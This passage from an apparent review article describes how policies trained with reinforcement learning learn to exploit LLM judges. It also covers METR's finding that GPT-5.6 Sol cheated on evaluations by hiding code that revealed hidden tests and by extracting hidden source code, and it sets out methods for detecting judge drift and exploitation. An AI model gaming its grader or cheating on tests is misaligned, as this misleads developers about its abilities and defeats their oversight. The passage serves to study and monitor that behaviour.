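The rubrics help explain why, since about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric writer can easily list five symptoms that an answer should mention but can't list every false statement it might contain. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since they didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

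The instructions for the comparison without a rubric also counted against the kind of answer that training had produced. They listed conciseness as a quality to score and included a rule that a response listing many items with several mistakes should score lower than a shorter, accurate one. The drop in factual correctness is still worrying, but the 78.4% might be lower with other instructions, and no expert compared the answers.

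A calibration sample can miss a model's exploitation of the judge. If experts mark the same criteria as the judge, they may agree with it on every one while the answers get worse. Also asking experts for an overall verdict, before they see the rubric, would give them a chance to notice the decline.

### Would a more capable judge be safer?

The strong judge did much better than the weak one, but two judges are too few to explain why. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested 12 combinations of policy and judge on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The two policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion. Each judge read the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes".

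Wang measured accuracy on 200 problems that the policies hadn't trained on. These are five of the combinations:

| Judge | Policy | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Answers correct, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
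| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 combinations, and four points is about the margin of error for 200 problems. Small gains are still possible, since one run gained 8.5 points.

Accuracy might have stayed flat because these small policies couldn't learn from any reward, so Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. On 500 problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward seems to have held it back. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, but the interval (−1.5 to 5.9) includes zero, so its flat accuracy may have nothing to do with the judge.

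The accuracy of the training outputs rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 51% to 74%, which could have misled a developer watching them. The policy picks its words partly at random during training, and it became less random as training went on. Its training outputs therefore came closer to the answers that were already most probable, which raised the outputs' accuracy without improving those answers. In the four combinations with rising accuracy that Wang checked, this drop in randomness explained most of the increase.

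The solutions that got past the judges contained no strange text and weren't unusually long, so exploits of this kind would be hard to spot by skimming. An AI agent classified the first error in 220 of them and found that 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 made an arithmetic mistake and 28 misread a quantity. A few turned out to be correct. In one accepted solution, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

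### What 12 combinations cannot settle

Wang wanted to know whether the speed and extent of exploitation depend on how good the judge is or on its lead over the policy. If the lead matters, a judge that is safe today will become unsafe as the policy improves, even if the judge stays just as accurate on today's outputs.

The evidence suggests that the extent of exploitation depends on the quality of the judge. Wang measured quality before training by how often a judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between this measure and the eventual extent of exploitation was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14), so better judges tended to end up passing fewer wrong answers. Larger judges did better than smaller ones from the same family, but size was a poor guide across families. With the smaller policy, the false-positive rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47 for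 a 7B Qwen judge, from 0.28 to 0.76 for an 8B Llama judge, and from 0.27 to 0.89 for a 7B OLMo judge.

Wang measured speed by how many steps the false-positive rate took to cover half the distance from its starting value to 1 (from 0.40 to 0.70 in the worked example). The 3B Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the smaller policy than the 7B judge had over the larger one. If a bigger lead gave more protection, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to reach the halfway point, but it took about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge.

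This comparison counts against the idea that the lead sets the speed, but the 12 combinations together can't separate the two explanations. Wang calculates the lead by subtracting a fixed amount for each policy, based on its starting accuracy, from the judge's quality, so only the difference between the two policies can distinguish the explanations. The intervals for the difference between the two correlations include zero for both speed and extent, and they are too narrow because the combinations share judges and policies.

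This study barely tests judges weaker than the policy, the case that should worry developers of the strongest models. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved nearly as many problems (58.5%, compared with 61%). Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang reports checking all the figures and reading all the samples of answers.

### Which weakness does the policy find first?

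A judge may have a dozen weaknesses, but a policy can only learn to use one that it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which weakness a policy would exploit. They define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

A pattern's propensity is the share of the starting policy's outputs that follow it, and its false-positive rate is the share of those outputs that the judge accepts. With 256 outputs per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of outputs and that the judge accepts 60% of the time receives 256 × 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 6.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of outputs receives about 0.7, so the policy should learn the first pattern sooner.

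Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen policy on maths problems, using judges that compared its answer with the correct one. They studied 14 known patterns that contain no real mathematics, including meaningless characters, bare claims to be right and text that imitates instructions to the grader. The policy almost never produced these by itself (19 times in 174,760 outputs), so they added them to its earlier training examples at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% each. They rotated these shares so that every pattern was rare in one version and common in another.

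The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which covered seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited if, at two checks in a row, the share of outputs that followed the pattern and were wrong but that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points.

| Predictor, measured before training | First exploited pattern ranked highest |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs |
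| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern the model exploited did not rank highest on either factor alone. Exposure also predicted the timing fairly well, and patterns with twice the exposure were exploited in about half as many steps. In the main runs, no pattern that started below 1.92 expected rewards per step took hold.

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors predicted different winners, and exposure was correct every time. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern, and exposure was correct in three. In the fourth, the pattern that exposure wrongly predicted would win got past the judge 30% of the time, only slightly more often than the policy's ordinary answers (26%), so the policy gained little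 by producing it.

Higher overall accuracy did not prevent a judge from being exploited. Models exploited one judge in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a less accurate judge in only one of three. The more accurate judge was better at grading normal answers but accepted some meaningless answers much more often.

### Why hard prompts are riskier

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures up to 9.4 stayed rare. GRPO explains much of this difference, because it scales each score by the rest of its group:

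advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation)

An exploit's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only one of eight answers to pass, but 0.54 if six of the eight pass. Across the vulnerable judges, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, which may account for some of the difference.

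Hard prompts are also difficult for experts, who take longer to judge them and are more likely to disagree about them. A calibration sample with few hard prompts could miss the cases where exploitation starts.

Exposure predicts only which pattern takes over first. In several runs, a second pattern with a higher false-positive rate later replaced it. Once most answers in a group use the first exploit, the group average is close to that exploit's pass rate, so only a pattern that passes more often can beat the average. Lyu and colleagues blocked the main run's first pattern in two runs, but another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had.

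The perfect record calls for some caution because the 12 runs started from only three versions of one policy, and Lyu and colleagues had deliberately made the patterns common enough to matter. Their detectors also ignored answers with real mathematical work, so they would have missed the fluent wrong solutions in Wang's study. Nobody planted those solutions, yet with the 1.5B policy and the 3B judge, roughly one training output in six was a wrong answer that the judge accepted from the start. In practice, ordinary mistakes may therefore come up in training far more often than strange text.

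### Biases that come with good answers

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a weakness into the judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One LLM judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second added half a point whenever it found a certain feature, either specific words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular format. The researchers could therefore track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

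The researchers trained a 4B Qwen model on general instructions and on medical conversations, with one bias per run. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings. The exceptions were the blessings bias in the general instructions and the format bias in the medical conversations. The researchers suggest that the model produced blessings and the format too rarely in those settings to discover the biases.

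The six exploited biases took hold at very different times:

| Task | Bias | Odds ratio | Training step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| General | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| General | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| General | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers. A value of 1 means it is equally common in both, and a lower value means it is more common in unsuccessful ones. Features that were more common in unsuccessful answers took longer to exploit, presumably because training was discouraging those answers for other reasons. There are only six settings, but the order is consistent within each task. This pattern suggests that models could learn to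 exploit a judge's bias towards something harmless or useful, such as a reassuring tone, before anyone thinks to look for it.

Once exploitation began, for most biases, use of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The format spread more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it got the format right only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others.

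Models that learned to exploit the judge did worse on separate tests than the model trained without a bias. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bias raised this to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1, while training with the biases for words and blessings raised it only slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2. The rubric score used as the clean reference also comes from an LLM judge with unknown biases of its own. A fixed half-point bonus is probably easier to exploit than most natural biases.

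### Do these results apply to larger models?

Most of the policies in these studies have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the companies that build the leading models don't publish comparable experiments. There is some evidence that size alone doesn't prevent exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14B and 32B policies. The panel scored the larger policies higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues earlier found that a 6B policy overoptimised about as much as a 1.2B one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

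The basic mechanism should apply at any model size, because it requires only a judge with some false positives and a policy that sometimes triggers them. The rates and step counts probably won't carry over. A stronger policy makes fewer simple mistakes, so the errors in Wang's study would come up less often. But it can also produce outputs that a small model can't. The 4B model struggled with a strict format, which slowed its exploitation, and a leading model wouldn't have that trouble. It might also write errors that only a specialist would notice, and a judge no better than the policy would offer little protection against those.

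A strong model may use exploits even when it can do the task honestly, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

### How cheating changes a headline result

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

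The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, and only the verdict on the cheating attempts differs. That changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

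None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Any cheating METR failed to detect still counts as success, which has the opposite effect. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different result in another setup.

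These attempts targeted tests and hidden files, not an LLM judge's opinion, and METR tested a finished model without tracing the behaviour to its training. But the case shows that a few disputed verdicts can determine the main reported figure. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities are not significantly beyond the state of the art.

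## When scores move, what has changed?

Suppose the judge in the worked example passed 70% of outputs in January and passes 82% in June. The outputs may have improved, or someone may have replaced the judge's model or edited its prompt. The judge may also be the same while the outputs include more of the kinds it gets wrong, because a model learned to exploit it or because users now ask different questions. The experts' standard can change too, which changes the gap between judge and experts even if the judge's score stays the same.

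"Judge drift" can refer to any of these changes in agreement, but some sources use it more narrowly, so it is safer to name the cause. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term for an unchanged judge that agrees less with people as the cases change, while *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses it for a judge that has changed.

Each row of the table after the first changes one thing. The last two columns show what happens when today's judge and today's experts rescore January's outputs.

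| What changed | Judge passes, June outputs | Experts accept, June outputs | Gap in points | Today's judge passes, January outputs | Today's experts accept, January outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 60% | +10 | 70% | 60% |
| Outputs improved | 82% | 84% | −2 | 70% | 60% |
| Judge replaced by a more lenient one | 82% | 60% | +22 | 82% | 60% |
| Outputs moved to where the judge errs | 82% | 60% | +22 | 70% | 60% |
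| Experts became stricter | 70% | 48% | +22 | 70% | 48% |

The gap doesn't show the cause, since it is 22 points in three rows. It also shrinks from +10 to −2 when the outputs improve, even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Having the judge and the experts score the same January outputs again separates the causes. If today's judge scores them differently, the judge has changed. If today's experts label them differently without seeing the old labels, the experts' standard has changed. If neither result changes, the new outputs are responsible. Expert labels on the June outputs then show whether more of them are acceptable or the judge is making more mistakes.

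Several causes can also act at once. If the outputs improve while the experts become stricter, the acceptance rate could stay at 60% and hide both changes, so a developer shouldn't stop looking after finding one explanation.

### When the experts' standard moves

Testing agencies check whether the scoring standard has moved by having current raters rescore responses from an earlier test, a method called trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) notes that the same issues arise when an agency replaces one automated scoring engine with another.

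Raters disagree with each other even when the standard is stable, so the rescoring needs a baseline. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, uses how well raters agreed the first time. On two- and three-point questions in its national school tests, agreement between old and new scores should be within 8% of that earlier figure. The scoring procedure also has to stay the same. NCES reports that agreement between raters on its writing test differed significantly between 2002 and 2007, mainly because its scoring procedures had changed. In 2002, pairs or groups of raters often discussed difficult responses, but in 2007 each rater scored alone.

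The choice of responses to rescore can make raters appear to drift. In an example from Donoghue and Sgammato, the second score is a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, whatever the first score was. If half of the rescored responses originally got a 1 and half a 2, the average stays at 1.5. If 90 out of 100 originally got a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the raters seem to have become stricter. If 80 out of 100 originally got a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the raters seem more lenient. A developer who has experts relabel only the outputs they originally accepted would have the same problem, because every changed label would be a rejection.

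Donoghue and Sgammato avoid the problem by grouping responses by their first score. For responses that first got a 2, for example, they compare today's scores with the scores a second rater gave such responses in the original round. This requires two independent ratings from that round, which is another reason to store individual ratings.

An easier check is to repeat a few old outputs in a new batch without telling the experts. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators mark examples of a writing habit in research papers as annoying or not. Each relabelled 80 examples, and one gave the same label to 61 while the other did so for 67. The few changes to and from "annoying" were roughly balanced, so most of the inconsistency looks like noise. But the second annotator marked 10.0% of examples from 2026 papers as annoying in a batch labelled on a later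 day, compared with 5.6% earlier. Eighty repeats are too few to tell whether that annotator's standard had moved slightly.

If the experts changed their standard because they found a better criterion while grading, the developer should probably keep the new labels. The developer should then recalculate the judge's error rates against those labels before attributing the wider gap to the judge.

### A betting test on frozen labels

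Rescoring old outputs with today's judge is much cheaper than having experts relabel them. Li turns this into a continuous test for a company that monitors a live product. A cheap judge scores every output, a stronger judge scores a sample, and an alarm fires when quality seems to have fallen. The stronger judge is usually another company's model, and that company can update it without warning, so a stricter judge may set off the alarm even if the product hasn't become worse.

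Li adds an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs that people have already labelled. The developer sets it aside before monitoring begins and never changes the labels. At regular intervals, such as after every fifth live output, a program picks one anchor at random and sends it to the current judge. It then calculates

gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the gap is 0.5 when the judge and the label agree, 1 when the judge passes an output that people rejected, and 0 when it fails one that they accepted. Before monitoring begins, the developer calculates the average gap over the anchors. The judge in the worked example wrongly passes 16% of them, wrongly fails 6%, and agrees with the label on the other 78%, so its average gap is 0.16 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.55.

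To test whether the average has moved, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each rescored anchor multiplies the gambler's money by

e = 1 + bet × (gap − 0.55)

This factor is called an e-value. With a bet of 0.5, a mistaken pass gives 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.55) = 1.225, so the gambler now has about $1.23. If the judge and the label agree on the next anchor, the factor is 0.975 and the money falls to $1.19. The gambler can change the bet, but only based on earlier anchors.

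If the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair, because the average factor is 0.16 × 1.225 + 0.78 × 0.975 + 0.06 × 0.725 = 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. *Testing by Betting while Borrowing and Bargaining* (2024) therefore treats the gambler's wealth as a measure of the evidence against the starting assumption, here that the judge is unchanged. The developer can check this wealth after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1 in 20.

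The more lenient judge in the table would raise mistaken passes to 25% and lower mistaken failures to 3%. If the bet stayed at 0.5, the gambler's money would grow by about 2.3% per anchor and typically reach $20 after about 130 anchors.

A second gambler bets that the judge has become stricter. Li's anchor alarm keeps the total false-alarm risk to at most 10% by firing only when either gambler reaches $20. If the judge scores five separate criteria, there are ten gamblers, two for each criterion, and the threshold rises to $100.

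A stricter judge also lowers the scores of live outputs, so both alarms may fire. Li's rule uses their order and a waiting period, called the guard window, to choose between three verdicts:

- **None:** neither alarm has fired.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm has fired, either alone, before the main alarm or within the guard window after it.
- **System:** the main alarm has fired, and the anchor alarm hasn't fired by the end of the guard window.

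If both the product and the judge change, the verdict is meant to be "judge", because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. The developer has to recalibrate the judge before finding out whether the product has got worse.

### How well did the verdicts hold up?

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300, and ran each test 60 times. The outputs and human labels came from HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, and from a set of rated summaries. Of the three changes to the judge, a new model version and a stricter prompt were real. For the third, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores.

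In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The new judge was slightly more lenient, raising average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every fifth output, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2, with a median delay of 498 outputs, or about 100 rescored anchors. A separate comparison in the paper reports a 97% detection rate, probably because it excludes two alarms that came before the change.

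Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one of them rescored after every 20th output, the method detected the same change in only 4 of 60 runs. On the summaries, the larger set-up detected it in 50 of 60 runs.

When the judge became more lenient, Li never saw the method attribute the change in scores to the product. But this test partly favoured the method, because its main alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the live scores and could set off both alarms. With a guard window of 300 outputs, the method gave the intended verdict in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs and in all 120 runs with summaries. With a window of 50, it wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 29 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs.

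In half of those 120 runs, the product had also got worse. The method returned "judge" in 53 of these 60 runs, which Li's rule counts as correct, but the developer wouldn't learn from that result that the product had declined. When only the product got worse, the method detected it in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on the summaries.

The usual alternative is a rolling test, which compares the latest scores with the baseline each time a new score arrives. A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single test, but repeating the test hundreds of times makes a false alarm much more likely. On HelpSteer2 streams where nothing changed, the rolling test raised a false alarm 75% of the time, compared with 3% for the betting test. A more careful traditional method, with a threshold tuned on 60 unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% but caught the Gemini version change only 8% of the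 time.

Having too few anchors can be worse than having none if the developer trusts the verdict. In a test with an artificially harsh judge, 50 anchors and a window of 50, the method attributed 48 of 60 score changes to the product when the judge had caused all 60. The main alarm fired about 300 outputs before the anchors could respond. The developer therefore has to increase the number of anchors along with the number of live outputs the strong judge scores. Li's larger set-up cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output.

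### What changes when a new judge arrives?

When developers replace a judge deliberately, they can compare the old and new versions before the switch. If a score changes after the switch, they can't tell from the judge's accuracy alone where the change came from, a problem that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

Suppose a new judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.75 replaces the one in the worked example. It gives the correct verdict on 78% of outputs, as the old one did, but passes 58% of them instead of 70%. The score history would show a fall of 12 points, although the outputs are the same.

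Yang and colleagues tested two ways of upgrading a judge. One used four increasing sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other used four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They compared each judge's choices with reference preferences on three sets of paired answers, which gave 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases.

Only the step from the 1.7B to the 4B Qwen judge gave a statistically robust gain, and only on two of the three sets. On LLMBar, a set designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a clear difference, with accuracy changing by at most 2.2 points. Small gains could have gone unnoticed, particularly on LLMBar, which has only 419 examples. Stronger judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but the latest MiniMax judge still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed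 it.

Yang and colleagues also found that scoring software can distort the comparison. When two judges debated an answer, the program counted a first verdict it couldn't read as a vote for answer A. It kept no raw responses, so nobody could tell how much of the apparent gain came from the debate. Yang and colleagues recommend saving raw responses and recording how often the program fails to read them.

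Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked at individual scores as well as averages. They had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals from conference submissions. They then compared each version's top 30% of proposals, a selection an automated research system might make when choosing what to pursue.

| Judge replacement | Change in average score | Selected set that changed | Part beyond ordinary rescoring noise |
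|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not clearly different from zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the 300 proposals the same score. About 279 were tied, so at least 69 of the 90 places in the selected set had to go to tied proposals. If the new selection had been unrelated to the old one, about 70% of it would have changed, not much more than the 59% that actually changed.

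The new Mistral version accounts for only 14 points of the 59% turnover. Zhang and Yang scored every proposal twice with the same version and found that about 45% of the set would have changed anyway, because the old judge was already inconsistent. Gemma's 39% is stronger evidence that the replacement itself reordered the proposals, since ordinary noise explains only about four points of it.

The Mistral judge still wrote specific comments on the proposals, and the defects it listed still helped separate sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores, and the same version change caused no collapse on code reviews. The failure seems specific to this version's response to one prompt and task, so a developer can't rule it out by testing the model on other prompts or tasks.

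Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 judge calls on anchors before a new version of the judge goes live. If the new judge gives most anchors the same score, the developer should not deploy it. If the order of the outputs has changed more than ordinary noise would explain, the developer should rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge. If only the average has moved, a correction fitted to the anchors may be enough.

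They set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing much of their data, then tested them on new pairs. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors correctly showed that the judge had become stricter, but understated by how much. The two versions put 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of the wider set of proposals. Correction reduced the disagreement on the wider set to 19%.

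Li's betting test can also miss a change in the judge, because it tracks the average gap. Suppose a replacement judge in the worked example makes 2,000 mistaken passes and 1,000 mistaken failures, instead of 1,600 and 600. It still passes 70% of outputs, and its average gap is still 0.55, so the bets have no advantage. But its J has fallen from 0.50 to 0.33. Separate bets on the anchors that experts accepted and those they rejected would detect this drop, but would require a higher alarm threshold.

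### Why frozen anchors miss exploitation

Suppose the judge stays the same from January to June, but a model has learned to exploit it, as in the earlier example where specificity fell to 0.30 and the pass rate rose to 82%. The anchors still come from January, and an unchanged judge gives them the same verdicts, apart from random variation, so the anchor alarm should not fire. The main alarm should not fire either, because it only responds to falling scores. Unless there is a false alarm, Li's rule returns "none".

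Li didn't test a model trained against its judge, so this is an inference from the method's definitions. The anchor scores depend only on the fixed outputs, their labels and the current judge, and exploitation changes none of these. The method counts any change in the live outputs as a change in the system. With an added alarm for rising scores, it would return the verdict "system", but it would return the same verdict for a real improvement to 84%.

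The same limitation can make a better model look worse. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge failed so many of the better model's correct answers that the better model scored below the weaker one. If a company switched from the weaker model to the stronger one, the score would fall while the anchors held steady, and under Li's rule the company would conclude that the product had gotten worse.

Labels on earlier outputs miss exploitation of the judge, even when there are many labels. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge that is right about typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones. Suppose those make up 1% of outputs before training. The judge's average error is tiny, and a sample of 100 outputs would probably contain at most one of them. If training then multiplies their odds by 99, they make up half of all outputs, and a calibration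 that was accurate before training is no longer useful for the new outputs.

Only fresh expert labels on current outputs can distinguish exploitation from improvement. A change this large may take few labels to detect. If experts label 100 of the June outputs, they should reject about 40, of which the judge will have passed about 28, compared with 16 at the January rate. The estimated rise in the false-positive rate would be 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.08 even if the January rate came from only 500 labels. A smaller or rarer exploit would take more labels to find.

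Fresh labels can also ease the suspicion that a model is exploiting its judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's scores with an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small Qwen model produced during a training run. The judge's average score never exceeded the model's true accuracy, so there was no sign of exploitation. Labeling took almost no effort because there was an answer key, but most work that needs expert judgment doesn't have one.

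Fresh labels can also miss some of the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly fails a certain kind of good answer, training makes that kind rarer, and experts may never see it in a sample of current outputs. Those outputs can still look fine, so experts would have to compare them with answers from an earlier model or from people to notice the loss.

A second, stronger judge is a cheaper substitute for experts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one to score current outputs every 20 training steps and checks whether the gap between its scores and the training judge's is widening. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't cause such a trend, because the bias shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount. But some biases aren't constant. A preference for long answers would affect scores more as the answers got longer, and if both judges had it, both scores would rise and the gap might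 stay the same. A widening gap is therefore a good reason to call in experts, but their labels are still needed when the gap is steady.

Developers can also check fresh labels repeatedly without the false alarms that the rolling test produces. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) randomly selects some outputs for people to label as the outputs arrive, within a fixed budget. It combines these labels with the judges' scores to estimate the average human label, with an interval that remains valid whenever the developer stops. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies similar guarantees to decisions about adopting a new model version, and uses the judge to choose which prompts people label.

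To detect exploitation, a developer could also run the betting test on the judge's false-positive rate instead of the average gap, because the gap also moves when quality changes. The gambler would bet only on outputs that experts had just rejected. With a baseline rate of 0.40 and a bet of 0.5, each mistaken pass would multiply the money by 1.3 and each correct rejection by 0.8. If the true rate had risen to 0.70, the gambler would typically reach $20 after about 26 rejected outputs, which would require about 65 expert labels in total. The baseline would need a margin for error because it comes from a sample. Li's anchor baseline doesn't need one, since the judge scores every anchor before monitoring begins.

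## How often should the experts return?

Expert labels on current outputs can reveal that a policy is exploiting its judge, but the labels go out of date as the policy changes. A developer can bring the experts back on fixed dates, after a known change such as a new judge version, or when a cheaper measurement suggests a problem.

### Dates, changes and warning signs

A review without a fixed date may never happen. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges at Meta that check conversations between businesses' AI agents and their customers. One panel of judges had been in use for over a year before anyone compared it with independently audited labels. Its J for detecting conversations where the agent could have answered but didn't was −0.022, no better than guessing, although measurements of the panel's separate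 parts had all looked acceptable. J had risen to 0.55 by the fourth audit, but Meta also changed its guidelines, judges and reviewer training, so it's unclear how much the audits contributed.

Meta now calculates J over 14-day windows and tests its human reviewers every two weeks on cases with known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests quarterly checks for long-running research projects. Any fixed schedule can delay the response to a change in the judge. If a vendor updates the judge the day after a quarterly review, the developer will use the wrong error rates for almost three months.

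Regular reviews can also stop being informative. Late in Meta's record, the human reviewers' labels no longer disagreed with the audit on any measure. Luo and Gao take this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not that the reviewers had become perfect.

Reviewing after a known change avoids waiting for the next scheduled review. Luo and Gao call for a new estimate of J whenever the product, its traffic, the guidelines, the way of producing reference labels, or the judge's prompt or model changes. If only the judge changes, rescoring old outputs may be enough. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends rescoring them after any change of provider, model version or settings, and pausing or going back to the old version if agreement falls materially.

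A new policy or task type needs new labels. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system for which experts label recent outputs at each major version update. If the judge has become much worse, the developers train it further on those labels.

This schedule works only if someone knows about the change, so it misses a vendor's unannounced update or a gradual shift in users' questions. A policy in training changes at every step, but the developer may record an event only when a new version is ready.

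The developer could fill some of these gaps by calling in experts when warning signs appear, such as when the training judge and a stronger judge start to diverge, or when the betting test that Li runs on old labelled outputs approaches its threshold. *PromptOps* compared this approach with a fixed schedule in an experiment on 500 chatbot replies. A program rewrote the judge's instructions either at set points or whenever the judge's average error over the latest 20 or 50 replies reached a limit. The researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad replies after reply 214.

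| Rewriting method | Average error, set points | Average error, four error-triggered settings |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, which revises the whole prompt | 0.59 | 0.49 to 0.54 |
| Rubric synthesis, which revises only the rubric | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.56 |

The errors are in points on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven of the eight triggered settings matched or beat updating at set points, but the comparison favoured them. The change came exactly halfway between the scheduled updates at replies 163 and 265, and the best triggered setting updated the judge more often than the schedule did. The trigger also used an immediate human score for every reply, and a developer with that many labels wouldn't need a judge.

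In practice, the warning has to come from a small sample of labels, which is slow to show a change, or from other models, which may share the judge's blind spots. Neither will reveal a problem that the chosen statistic doesn't measure.

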